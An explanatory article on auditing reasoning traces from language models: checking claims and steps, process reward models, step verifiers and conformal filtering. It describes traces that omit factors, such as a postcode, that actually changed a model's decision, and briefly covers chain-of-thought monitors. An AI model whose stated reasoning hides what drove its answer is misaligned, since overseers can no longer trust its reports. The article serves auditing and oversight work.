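# Reasoning traces as evidence for auditing AI outputs

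## What is a reasoning trace, and what can an outside auditor use it for?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model generates between receiving a question and giving its final answer. It may be three lines of arithmetic or many pages of attempts and corrections. Most of it is in ordinary language, so a person or a program outside the model can read it and look for mistakes. The reason to check is strongest where a wrong answer does harm. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that responsible use of language models in sensitive fields requires auditing the reasoning behind an answer as well as the answer, but that a trace alone is an unreliable guide to that reasoning. These positions are compatible because a trace can be good evidence on one question and weak evidence on another.

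### How a model generates a trace and then an answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes each new token from all the text so far, including the question and everything it has already generated, so the trace becomes part of the input from which it computes its answer. *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. In the working, the model divides 1071 by 462, leaving 147, then divides 462 by 147, leaving 21, and finds that 21 goes into 147 exactly. The number 21 is therefore already in the input when the model generates its answer.

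Written working helps because of how models are built. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer architecture, in which every token passes through a fixed number of layers of computation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that results from later layers can reach earlier ones only through generated text. Any long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to run through the trace, which serves as working memory. The paper adds that other relevant reasoning can happen inside the layers and not appear in the trace.

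The practice began with prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples, usually eight, before a new question. Sufficiently large models then followed the same format, writing out the steps before the answer. The researchers preferred the term "chain of thought" to "solution" or "explanation" partly because those typically come after an answer.

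In late 2024, developers began to train models specifically to reason at length. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which the company trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts and so makes the behaviour behind them more likely. A few months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described one such procedure in detail. Its experimental model, R1-Zero, had to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward depended on whether the answer and format were correct, not on the content of the reasoning.

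This history matters to an auditor because it affects how much pressure there was on the trace to look presentable. Korbak and colleagues point out that when a model reasons only because a prompt asks for it, the steps face the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. Rewards for final answers shape a trace only indirectly, so they put less of this pressure on it. The difference is less clear in finished products, though. For the released R1 model, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language and graded both the reasoning and the answer for safety.

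### Which text is the auditor reading?

Studies of model "reasoning" or "explanations" examine at least five different kinds of text, and a finding about one kind may not hold for the others.

The raw trace is the reasoning exactly as the model generated it. OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, writes this text to an "analysis" channel and its answer to a "final" channel, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

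A trace summary is a shorter version of the raw trace that users see in its place. Anthropic states that the model writing the summary is different from the one answering the question. The three lines of working on 1071 and 462 are such a summary. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, in which developers can request a summary but not the raw trace. An auditor of a summary is reading one model's account of another model's text. The summary may omit errors in the raw trace or introduce new ones. *DeepSeek-R1*, however, uses "summary" to mean the final response.

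A post-hoc explanation is a justification written after an answer has been given, so it cannot have contributed to that answer. It may also come from a different model. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment on readers' trust that used answers and raw traces from DeepSeek R1, summaries of those traces written by GPT-4o-mini, and post-hoc explanations written by DeepSeek V3.

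The written solution is the working that a model shows the reader as part of its answer, such as a proof or a legal analysis. In the prompting experiments of 2022, the solution and the trace were the same text. A model trained to reason generates its trace first and then the solution, which may be tidier or follow different steps.

An action log lists each tool call an agent makes and what the tool returned. An agent is a model that can use tools such as a search engine or a database. In Anthropic's example, a user asks about the weather in Paris, and the record holds some reasoning, a call to a weather service, the result (20°C and sunny) and the reply. The result comes from the weather service, so an auditor can check what the model wrote against it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) suggests replaying the logged calls to see whether the agent's account of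 its progress matches its behaviour.

### Who counts as an external auditor

The auditor may be the organisation that deploys the model, a reviewer it hires, a regulator, or another model. An audit is "external" here if it checks the output without relying on the model's own assurance, for example by redoing a sum, looking up a cited judgment or running the code. Asking the model whether it is sure of its reasoning does not count, because the answer comes from the model being audited. A bank's own staff can therefore audit the bank's model externally, even though they are not independent of the bank.

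Software can also read traces. Korbak and colleagues describe automated monitors that flag suspicious traces, after which the operator can block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. If the monitor is a second copy of the same model, it may repeat the first copy's mistakes.

Most external auditors work from text, and some can also rerun the model on altered inputs. Few can examine the model's internal computation. Nwadike and colleagues note that many developers of frontier systems share neither the weights nor the internal activations, and that outsiders often cannot get the raw trace either.

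### Checking the argument and inferring the process

An auditor can check a trace as an argument, asking whether its statements are true, whether each step follows from the ones before it, and whether the steps together support the answer. The result doesn't depend on who or what produced the text. Nwadike and colleagues call the property being checked validity, meaning that each step is correct under the rules of its field and that the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. They recommend mechanical checks, such as verifying the arithmetic, wherever the subject allows them, and they treat judgments against a written rubric as weaker evidence.

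Alternatively, the auditor can use the trace to work out what caused the answer. This use depends on the trace's faithfulness, the degree to which it reports the factors that determined the answer. According to Barez and colleagues, the steps in a faithful trace must have made a difference, the conclusion must depend on them, and the trace must include every critical cause, though it need not record every internal computation. They also list logical soundness, but concede that it is not a strict condition, because a model can reason badly and a trace can report that reasoning accurately. Soundness is better assessed in the argument check.

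Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean different things. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that it most often means consistency with the question and the earlier steps, and only sometimes accuracy about the model's internal reasoning. A high faithfulness score in the more common sense therefore describes the written argument and doesn't show whether the trace matches the model's internal reasoning.

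A trace can be a sound argument for an output but a poor account of how the model reached it. Suppose a lender's policy is to decline anyone whose monthly debt payments would exceed 35% of income. One applicant earns £4,000 a month and would owe £1,500. The model's trace divides £1,500 by £4,000, gets 37.5%, compares it with the limit and recommends declining. Every step is correct, but when an auditor reruns the application with a different postcode and the same finances, the model recommends approval. The postcode affected the outcome, and the trace never mentions it.

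A second applicant also earns £4,000 but would owe £1,300, which is 32.5% of income. The trace contains the wrong figure, 37.5%, and the model recommends declining. When the auditor corrects the figure and lets the model continue from there, the recommendation changes to approval. Changing the postcode, or any other detail that should be irrelevant, has no effect. The trace is therefore a good account of how the model reached its recommendation, even though the argument in it is wrong.

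The lender's policy supports the first refusal, and the lender could defend that decision on the figures. It could not defend approving another applicant with the same figures because of their postcode. The second refusal is wrong, but the lender can see which sum to fix. Researchers have documented many real traces that, like the first applicant's, omit a factor that changed the answer, but experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

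### Three faults, and which use each one needs

A false statement misdescribes the case, a source or the world. Lee and Hockenmaier use a narrower definition, calling a step "ungrounded" if it is not factually true according to the question or the evidence supplied with it. An invalid inference is a step that does not follow from earlier ones, including a calculation error. The same sentence can be either, depending on what the auditor compares it with. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of the claim that Albert Einstein died in 1965. The claim is ungrounded if the supplied document gives the year as 1955, and it is an invalid inference if earlier steps have established that he was born in 1879 and died at 76.

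An auditor can find either fault by checking only the argument. Finding one shows that the trace as written does not support the answer, but the answer may still be correct. Barez and colleagues describe a trace in which a model miscalculates a triangle's longest side as 16, but later adds the correct length, 13, to the other two sides and gets the right perimeter.

In this setting, bias means that a factor that should play no part in a decision systematically shifts it. Sometimes the trace cites the factor openly, as when it gives an applicant's district as a reason for distrust, and a reader can object to it like any other bad premise. If the trace never cites the factor, the bias is unverbalised, and closer reading will not find it. The auditor then needs evidence beyond the trace about how the model reached its decision. The usual tool is a counterfactual pair, which is two inputs that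 differ in one attribute, such as the two postcodes above. The auditor needs many pairs to show a systematic shift, because a model's output can vary between runs on identical input.

### How to measure an auditor's accuracy

Auditors make mistakes too, and of two kinds. They miss real faults and they flag sound work. Measuring either requires a set of traces whose faults someone already knows. Annotators may label the traces by hand, or researchers may plant the faults, as Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, did by inserting a single wrong calculation or wrong premise into otherwise correct traces. Suppose an auditor reviews 1,000 labelled traces, with these invented results:

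| | Auditor flags | Auditor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty traces | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Sound traces | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of faulty items that the auditor flags, here 150 of 200, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the auditor flags, here 80 of 800, or 10%. Prevalence is the share of all items that are faulty, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%.

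The share of an auditor's flags that are correct depends on how common faulty traces are. In the table, 150 of the 230 flags are correct, about 65%. If the same auditor checked 1,000 traces of which only 20 were faulty, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, it would flag 15 faulty traces and 98 sound ones, so only about 13% of its flags would be correct. Many test sets contain far more errors than ordinary use does, so an auditor that looks efficient on such a set can give its operators mostly false alarms in practice.

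Raw agreement with the correct labels is a poor measure for a related reason. If 2% of traces are faulty, an auditor that passes everything agrees with the labels 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the table, the auditor and the labels agree on 870 traces, so observed agreement is 0.87. The auditor flags 23% of traces, and 20% are faulty. If the flags were random, the auditor and the labels would agree on "faulty" with probability 0.23 × 0.20 and on "sound" with probability 0.77 × 0.80, for a total of 0.662. Kappa is (0.87 − 0.662) / (1 − 0.662), or about 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With only 20 faulty traces in 1,000, agreement rises to almost 0.90 while kappa drops to about 0.20. The auditor that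 passes everything scores 0. Researchers also use kappa to compare two human reviewers, which gives some idea of how clear-cut the labels were.

Some studies measure "recall" on correct answers instead of faults, so published figures are not always comparable. Palod and colleagues define it as the share of correct answers that people accept. By that definition, the auditor in the table has a recall of 90% (720 of 800), even though it misses a quarter of the faults. Their measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is closer to what a decision-maker wants to know. The equivalent figure for this auditor is 6.5% (50 of the 770 traces it passed).

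## How are the factual claims in a trace checked?

False statements are usually the easiest faults to find in a trace because an auditor can check them against a source without following the rest of the argument. To check a whole trace, the auditor splits the text into single claims, restores the context each one needs, and sets aside text that makes no claim about the world. The auditor then looks for sources and labels each remaining claim supported, contradicted or undetermined. Language models can perform all of these steps and have performed most of them in recent studies.

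### Turning a trace into a list of claims

Suppose someone asks whether the Victorian engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel could have travelled on the London Underground, and a model generates this invented trace:

> The first line opened in 1863. He died in 1869, so he could have. Wait, that's wrong, he died in 1859. If he had lived to seventy, he could have ridden it. He did see his Clifton Suspension Bridge open, and he had probably studied the plans for the line. So the answer is no.

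| Text in the trace | Claim to look up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The first line opened in 1863" | The first London Underground line opened in 1863 | Supported |
| "He died in 1869" | Brunel died in 1869 | Contradicted, but the model withdraws it |
| "he died in 1859" | Brunel died in 1859 | Supported |
| "If he had lived to seventy" | None, because this is a supposition | Not applicable |
| "He did see his Clifton Suspension Bridge open" | Brunel was alive when the bridge opened | Contradicted (it opened in 1864) |
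| "he had probably studied the plans" | Brunel studied the plans for the line | Undetermined |

The answer depends only on the opening date and the corrected date of death, and sources support both. The mistake about the bridge doesn't affect the answer, so an auditor would pass it.

Most of the factual claims in a trace can't be used as search queries until the auditor puts the names back in. For example, "He died in 1859" is true of Brunel but not of Charles Dickens. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) extracted facts from traces with a prompt that accepts only complete sentences that make sense alone, which excludes plans, bare names and remarks about the question. They also removed facts that only repeated the question and statements that gave away the answer, because they wanted to study the other facts the model had recalled. An auditor has no reason to remove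 statements that give away the answer, since the answer is the claim that matters most.

Long traces are harder to sort because they also contain suppositions, plans and changes of course. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divides steps into eight types, including facts, assumptions, restatements, plans and reflections, and draws links between them. An "attack" link runs from a statement to a later one that contradicts or corrects it. Pairs of annotators labelled 31 traces independently. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.89 for types and 0.92 for links. Measured against the human labels, the best language models had an F1 score of 0.87 for types but only 0.65 for links. (F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of human labels that it finds.) Software can therefore recognise a supposition fairly reliably,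 but it is worse at identifying which later steps rely on a given claim.

Where to split the text is partly a matter of judgment. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, point out that a single sentence may be a suitable unit for a source check but contain several calculations that need separate checks. Two members of their laboratory labelled 48 traces that had already been divided into 334 steps. They agreed least on whether a step introduced an unsupported premise, with a kappa of 0.65, compared with 0.73 on invalid inferences and 0.86 on whether later steps reused an error.

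### Looking the claims up

Gekhman and colleagues checked each extracted fact with a separate call to Gemini-2.5-Flash with web search. The possible labels were "correct", "incorrect", "unknown" and, for claims that make no sense without more context, "illegal". The researchers then checked ten "correct" and ten "incorrect" labels by hand and agreed with all twenty. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a checker that is wrong one time in ten would still get all twenty right about 12% of the time.

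Their prompt also told the model to answer "incorrect" if it found no evidence either way. Auditors should be careful with that rule because, as Yu and colleagues explain, the meaning of a missing source depends on the task. If the answer has to be based on a document that the user supplied, a claim with no support in that document is a fault. In an open search, failing to find a source does not show that a claim is false. Perhaps nobody recorded whether Brunel looked at the plans, for example. But if the answer depends on a claim marked "undetermined", the auditor has not established that the trace supports the answer.

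*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) sorts the errors of a very small automatic checker, with one billion parameters. The checker accepted claims that merely shared words with the source, failed to combine evidence from several sentences, and mishandled negation and dates. It also rejected whole claims because one part lacked explicit evidence. Larger models may do better, but it is sensible to test any checker for these errors before relying on it.

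The factual claims in a trace need checking even when the model does well on factual quizzes. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes "context-sensitive" errors, in which a model that has the relevant knowledge still generates a false statement because of the surrounding reasoning.

### How a false claim spreads

If the model had not corrected the date of Brunel's death, it would have answered yes. The step from "he died in 1869" and "the line opened in 1863" to "he could have" is valid, so an auditor who checked only the logic would have found nothing wrong. Yu and colleagues give the example of graph-colouring puzzles, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Models may add a connection that is not in the puzzle and then reason correctly about the wrong network.

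Calculation errors spread in the same way. In one trace from the survey, a model gives the remainder of 1,024 divided by 33 as 29, when it is 1. It gets three more remainders wrong and uses them all in later multiplications. Correcting only the final number would leave the faulty derivation in place. The auditor has to correct the error and then recheck every later step that relies on it. Until then, the auditor has to treat those steps as unsupported, even if some happen to be true.

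A withdrawn claim should not count as a fault, because no later step relies on it. Lee and colleagues found that models checked a recent step about 19 times per trace and a complete answer about 6 times. When a model corrected a statement, the correction was more likely to be right than the original. In traces from reasoning models, most of the wrong steps were not used to derive the final answer. An auditor who counted every false sentence would fail many sound traces and penalize models for correcting themselves.

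If a trace withdraws a claim, the auditor still has to confirm that the model doesn't rely on it later. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports cases in which a model identified a false statement in the question and then continued as though it were true.

The checks described so far apply only to the written argument. Lee and colleagues also measured which steps had a causal effect on later ones inside the model, and these effects did not match the links in the text. A claim that the model withdraws in the trace may still have influenced its answer.

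### How common are false claims in traces?

Lu and colleagues used questions about the technical standards that define internet protocols, whose correct answers are on record. In traces that led to correct answers, 0.7% of claims were false. The share was 12.8% in traces where the model answered a sound question incorrectly, and 18.1% in traces where the question contained false information and the model accepted it. Because the researchers selected these cases by outcome, the figures do not show how often false claims occur in ordinary use. They suggest that false claims are more common in traces with wrong answers, so false claims can help reviewers decide which traces to review first.

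Correcting a false claim in a trace and letting the model continue often doesn't fix the outcome. When the researchers edited faulty traces, the models accepted 72% of the edits, but only 22.5% of the edits reversed the wrong outcome. The auditor also has to check the new trace from the beginning.

In a larger experiment, Gekhman and colleagues compared traces with and without false facts. They had Gemini-2.5-Flash generate 100 traces for each of 1,000 questions in two sets of short factual questions. They discarded traces with no facts, or with facts that the checker could not classify as true or false. On SimpleQA-Verified, the model answered correctly in 41.4% of traces whose facts were all true and in 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

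Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so Yu and colleagues also compared traces for the same question. Traces with false facts still ended in wrong answers more often, but the gap was much smaller. The researchers note that even this comparison does not prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because they observed the facts and did not insert them. For an auditor, the more important result may be that on SimpleQA-Verified, the model answered correctly in only 41.4% of the traces whose other facts were all correct. Correct supporting claims are therefore weak grounds for accepting an answer that the auditor has not checked directly.

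*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) measured final answers, not traces, so it is only sometimes relevant here. On six tests of long answers, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B made more false claims than comparable models without reasoning training. Factual precision (the share of claims that are correct) was 38.3% for QwQ-32B and 51.4% for its counterpart. The models differ in many ways besides reasoning, and newer models have overtaken all those measured above.

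### When the model misreads a good source

ProReviewer is an agent that reads scientific papers and writes peer reviews. As it reads, it keeps a log of claims, questions and notes, and every strength or weakness in the finished review has to cite entries in that log. An auditor can therefore check separately whether the log supports the review and whether the paper supports the log. Because the agent keeps and revises the log for use in the review, the log is tidier than a raw trace, and results for one may not carry over to the other.

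In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) had two expert reviewers check 120 review points from 30 papers. The cited log entries supported 118 of the points (98.3%), and 150 of the 172 entries (87.2%) were faithful to the paper. Of the 120 points, 101 (84.2%) passed both tests. About one point in seven was therefore supported by its log entries but cited at least one that misrepresented the paper. An auditor who never opened the paper would have missed all of these. Both reviewers labelled six of the papers, agreeing on 95% of labels (kappa 0.66), and one reviewer labelled each of the others.

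Most failures occurred when the agent read the paper. It sometimes took a number from the wrong row or column of a table, and 60% of these misreadings involved tables with merged or multi-level headings. In other cases, it recorded a result correctly but added an explanation that was not in the paper.

The audit covered only the points the agent made, so a review could score high for support despite serious omissions. Fang and colleagues also tested the agent on altered versions of 115 papers, each containing one deliberate logical error, and its reviews caught 27% of the errors.

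Models that search the web have a similar problem. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the cause of a wrong answer, which requires the correct answer and the "gold" documents that contain the evidence for it.

1. Software checks whether the search returned the gold documents, or others with the same information. If it did not, a language model judges the search queries. Good queries indicate a retrieval failure, and poor ones a pre-retrieval failure.
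2. The researchers rerun the model with the gold documents alone. If it still gets the answer wrong, they record an interpretation failure.
3. If it gets the answer right, they run it again with the gold documents mixed in with the other search results. A wrong answer now is a distraction failure.

The reruns take place even when the search has failed, so the method can assign more than one cause to a wrong answer. Its labels agreed closely with human judgments (kappa = 0.93). Distraction was the main problem for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest models in the study. They had found the evidence they needed, but conflicting pages misled them.

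One of the study's examples is the question of who has won the most Album of the Year awards. A page from before February 2024 lists two audio engineers tied at four wins, which is out of date. A page from 2026 gives Taylor Swift the most wins "among artists", which answers a narrower question. A claim copied from either page would have a real source. An auditor therefore has to check that the source matches both the wording of the claim and the date and scope of the question.

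This method suits test sets better than live decisions, because an auditor who already had the correct answer would have little need for the model's answer. Reference answers also become outdated. Hu and colleagues attribute 86% of the annotation errors they found to changing facts, and in most of those cases the correct answer had changed since someone recorded it.

### Removing claims until an error rate holds

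Checking every claim by hand takes a lot of work, and automatic labels come with no guarantee. Conformal filtering provides a guarantee, but it deletes text. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) starts with n past outputs in which people have labelled every claim. It also gives each claim a confidence score, for instance by generating five more answers to the same question and counting how many contain the claim.

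For each past output, they find the lowest score threshold that removes every false claim. They sort these n thresholds from low to high and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate that the user will tolerate. With 99 labelled outputs and α = 0.1, that is the 90th. From each new output, they delete every claim that scores below this threshold. The guarantee is:

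P(every remaining claim is correct) ≥ 1 − α

The method works because the new output also has a threshold, though it is unknown. If the new output is of the same kind as the old ones, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places among theirs, so there is a 90% chance that it is no higher than the 90th.

The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the new case and the labelled cases could have come in any order. It fails if the developer updates the model, if users start asking different kinds of questions, or if staff send only suspicious cases for filtering. "Correct" means whatever the labellers meant by it. An empty output has to count as free of error, and the software that joins the remaining claims together must not add or drop any. The confidence score can be poor, but the filter will then delete more true claims.

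The guarantee is also an average, over both new cases and possible sets of labelled examples. The experiments used 50 questions from each dataset and set the threshold on half of them. The share of error-free outputs varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so an organisation that labels one small set could get a noticeably worse rate than it asked for. The rate may also be worse on hard questions than on easy ones.

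How many claims filtering removes depends on how often the model was wrong to begin with. About 25% of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised that to about 80%, but removed around half of the claims. On mathematics problems, removing about 10% of claims raised the share of error-free outputs by about 15 percentage points. In one case GPT-4 had listed four people called John Estes, and the filter left only the blues musician, so the answer had no errors but wouldn't help a reader looking for one of the others.

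Reasoning steps cause a further difficulty because each may depend on earlier ones. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) discusses a solution that derives two expressions for the slope of a line, sets them equal, and then makes an error in a later calculation. Filtering claims one at a time removed the false results but also one of the slope expressions, so the next line referred to an expression that was missing.

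Their version requires every remaining claim to follow from the question, accepted facts and the claims before it. GPT-4o draws a graph of which claims depend on which, and the filter may keep a claim only if it also keeps everything that claim depends on. The formula is the same, with "correct" replaced by this stricter condition. On mathematics problems, the method met this condition 90% of the time while keeping close to 80% of the claims. When the researchers set α to 0.05 and asked a model to fill in the gaps left by the filter, its error rate fell from 28% to 10%. Filtering claims one at a time lowered it only to 26%.

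These tests used fairly short solutions, and GPT-4o had trouble drawing graphs for longer ones, so the method may not yet suit raw traces that run to many pages. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) samples outputs that already meet a calibrated confidence level instead of deleting claims afterwards. It reports more useful results than filtering, especially where claims depend heavily on one another.

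Filtering can also remove the answer. At α = 0.1, only 64% of the error-free solutions from Rubin-Toles and colleagues still contained a correct final answer. If the filter deletes a step the answer depends on, the remaining text may all be true and still not support the answer. The auditor should then send the case for review.

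## Can software find the step where the reasoning fails?

A trace can contain only true factual claims and still fail to support its answer, because one step may not follow from the steps before it. Step verifiers are programs that look for such steps. The best now catch most faulty steps in competition mathematics, but they are worse at locating the first error in an argument, and they miss many errors in research papers. Almost all the evidence comes from mathematics and science, where experts can usually agree on whether an argument contains a mistake. Solvers can also check steps if someone first translates the argument into formal logic, whereas step verifiers work on ordinary language.

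### What process reward models and critics learn

A process reward model takes the question and the steps so far and scores the latest step, usually from 0 to 1. At first, people supplied the training labels. In 2023, OpenAI researchers released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels on steps in model-written mathematics solutions. Human labels are expensive, so developers also generate labels automatically. In a common method, a model completes an unfinished solution many times, and the share of attempts that reach the known correct answer becomes the label for the last step of the unfinished solution.

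Labels of this kind measure how promising a step is, and a promising step can be invalid. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, which leaves 1/4. Crossing out digits is not a valid operation, but 16/64 does equal 1/4. If the model completes the solution eight times from there, all eight attempts will probably end in the right answer, and the step will get a label of 1. A sound first move in a hard proof may get a label near 0, because the model rarely finishes the proof.

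*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to process reward models in general, but some of these models have a different target. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) compares Skywork's models, which estimate the chance of success at each step, with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained to locate the first error. An auditor needs to know which kind of score a model produces before setting a threshold.

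How the software combines the step scores also matters. If four steps score 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the average is 0.7, the last score is 0.9 and the lowest is 0.2. The last score may be a reasonable forecast of success. The lowest is the most useful for checking the argument, because one faulty step is enough to leave the conclusion unsupported.

Developers often test a process reward model by having it choose the best of several solutions and counting how often its choice has the right final answer. *SAPO* (2026) reports that this test does not reliably show how accurately the model judges individual steps, and the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends reporting step-level results as well.

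A critic is a language model that writes out the faults it finds. It can be a general-purpose model with suitable instructions or one that developers have trained for the job. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, did the latter in two stages. They collected critiques from a stronger model, kept about 10,000 with correct verdicts, and trained smaller models to imitate them. Then they used reinforcement learning with the reward

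J + λR

where J is 1 if the critic's verdict on the solution is right and 0 otherwise. R applies only when the critic correctly rejects a solution, and is the share of revised solutions that reach the right answer after the original model has read the critique. The weight λ sets how much the second part counts.

The second part was included because imitation had taught the critic to give verdicts but not to find faults. After the first stage, one critic judged 80.6% of solutions correctly on a set of competition problems, up from 51.8% when the untrained model critiqued its own work. Yet its critiques raised the solver's success rate only from 14.4% to 15.0%. Tang and colleagues found that critics often reached correct verdicts through superficial or flawed reasoning. After reinforcement learning with both rewards, the solver's success rate was 21.2%. An auditor should therefore check the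 fault a critique alleges, because a critic can correctly reject a solution for the wrong reason.

### Hard2Verify and the failure to notice errors

ProcessBench, a test from 2024, measures how well a verifier finds the first error in a model-written mathematics solution. Most of its problems have a single short answer, and the models that wrote the solutions were much weaker than those of a year later. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify.

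Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify in October 2025 from 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended response. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions, and judged 780 of the steps incorrect. They graded strictly, marking a step incorrect if it lacked sufficient justification or depended on an earlier mistake, even if its own logic was sound.

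The researchers tested 29 verifiers and reported two measures. Let A be the share of correct steps that the verifier accepts, and C the share of incorrect steps that it catches. In the terms used earlier, C is recall and A is 100% minus the false-alarm rate. Then:

balanced accuracy = (A + C) / 2

balanced F1 = 2AC / (A + C)

Balanced accuracy is the ordinary average of the two rates. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean, which falls sharply if either rate is low. A verifier that accepts everything has a balanced accuracy of 50% and a balanced F1 of 0. (ProcessBench calls this measure simply "F1", although F1 usually means something else.)

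| Verifier | Steps: balanced accuracy | Steps: balanced F1 | First error: balanced accuracy | First error: balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5 | 85.8 | 70.6 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 83.1 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1 | 74.6 | 64.0 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2 | 24.7 | 52.4 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.8 | 35.5 | 41.8 | 37.3 |

A and C can be calculated from the two measures. GPT-4.1 scored 56.17 and 24.66 on steps, so A + C is 2 × 56.17 = 112.34, and AC is 24.66 × 112.34 / 2, or about 1,385. The two rates are therefore 98.2 and 14.1. Swapping A and C leaves both formulas unchanged, so the scores alone don't determine which rate is which, but Pandit and colleagues also plotted the rates, and weak verifiers accept almost every step. GPT-4.1 therefore accepted about 98% of correct steps and caught about 14% of incorrect ones. It would have flagged roughly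 110 of the 780 incorrect steps and passed the other 670. Few of its flags would have been false alarms, so an organisation that looked only at the flagged steps might have thought the verifier was excellent.

In one such miss, the open-weight critic Seed-OSS-36B accepted a proof step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but established it for only one input. The human graders objected that equality at a single point does not make two polynomials identical, but the critic did not mention the problem.

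GPT-5 scored 86.5% on labeling individual steps but only 70.6% on finding the first error. One likely reason is the strict grading. If an argument fails at step 4 and every later step depends on it, a verifier that notices the problem at step 5 gets most of the step labels right but still names the wrong first error. The instructions also affected the score, which rose to 76.7% when the researchers had GPT-5 label every step and then took the first one it marked wrong. The same change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5% to 66.1%.

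Pandit and colleagues describe the process reward models as worse than random guessing at this task, but they assume that guessing is right half the time on both faulty and sound solutions. The solutions average about nine steps, so a random guess would pick the exact faulty step much less often. A score of 37.3 is poor, but it does not mean that the model does worse than chance.

People also have trouble finding the exact step where the reasoning fails. In a pilot study for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had six annotators independently mark 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but they named the same first faulty step only 43% of the time, or 64% if steps one apart counted as agreement. Because the exact location is this uncertain, a flagged step is best treated as the place to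 start reading.

### Results from 2026 models

Newer models catch more errors, at least when they check the same proof several times. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each Hard2Verify solution and caught around 90% of the incorrect steps by counting a step as wrong if any run flagged it. How the runs are combined matters. Pandit and colleagues had taken a majority vote over repeated quick checks by a smaller model and gained almost nothing, whereas letting a model reason longer in a single check helped considerably. When any single flag counts, extra runs can't lower recall, but they can add false alarms.

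Barkallah and colleagues also tested a way of reorganising proofs before checking them. A model rewrites the proof as self-contained blocks, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. It then checks each block separately, assuming that any earlier results used there are correct. Another call to the model collects the objections and keeps those serious enough to count. In one olympiad solution, an earlier result showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used it as though all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which is a stronger claim. The block put the two statements next to each other, and the checker detected the difference. On Hard2Verify, the method found about as many incorrect steps as direct checking and flagged 28% fewer correct ones.

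Errors are harder to find in longer and more advanced arguments. The same researchers collected 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that their authors later acknowledged. After eight runs, GPT-5.4 mini still missed about 40% of the errors with either method. It also raised several objections per paper that matched no acknowledged error, though some of these may have been real errors. The researchers then used the stronger GPT-5.5 to check 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. In a single run, the block method found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for direct checking. The share of objections that were correct was similar, at 77% for the block method and 76% for direct checking. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few proofs.

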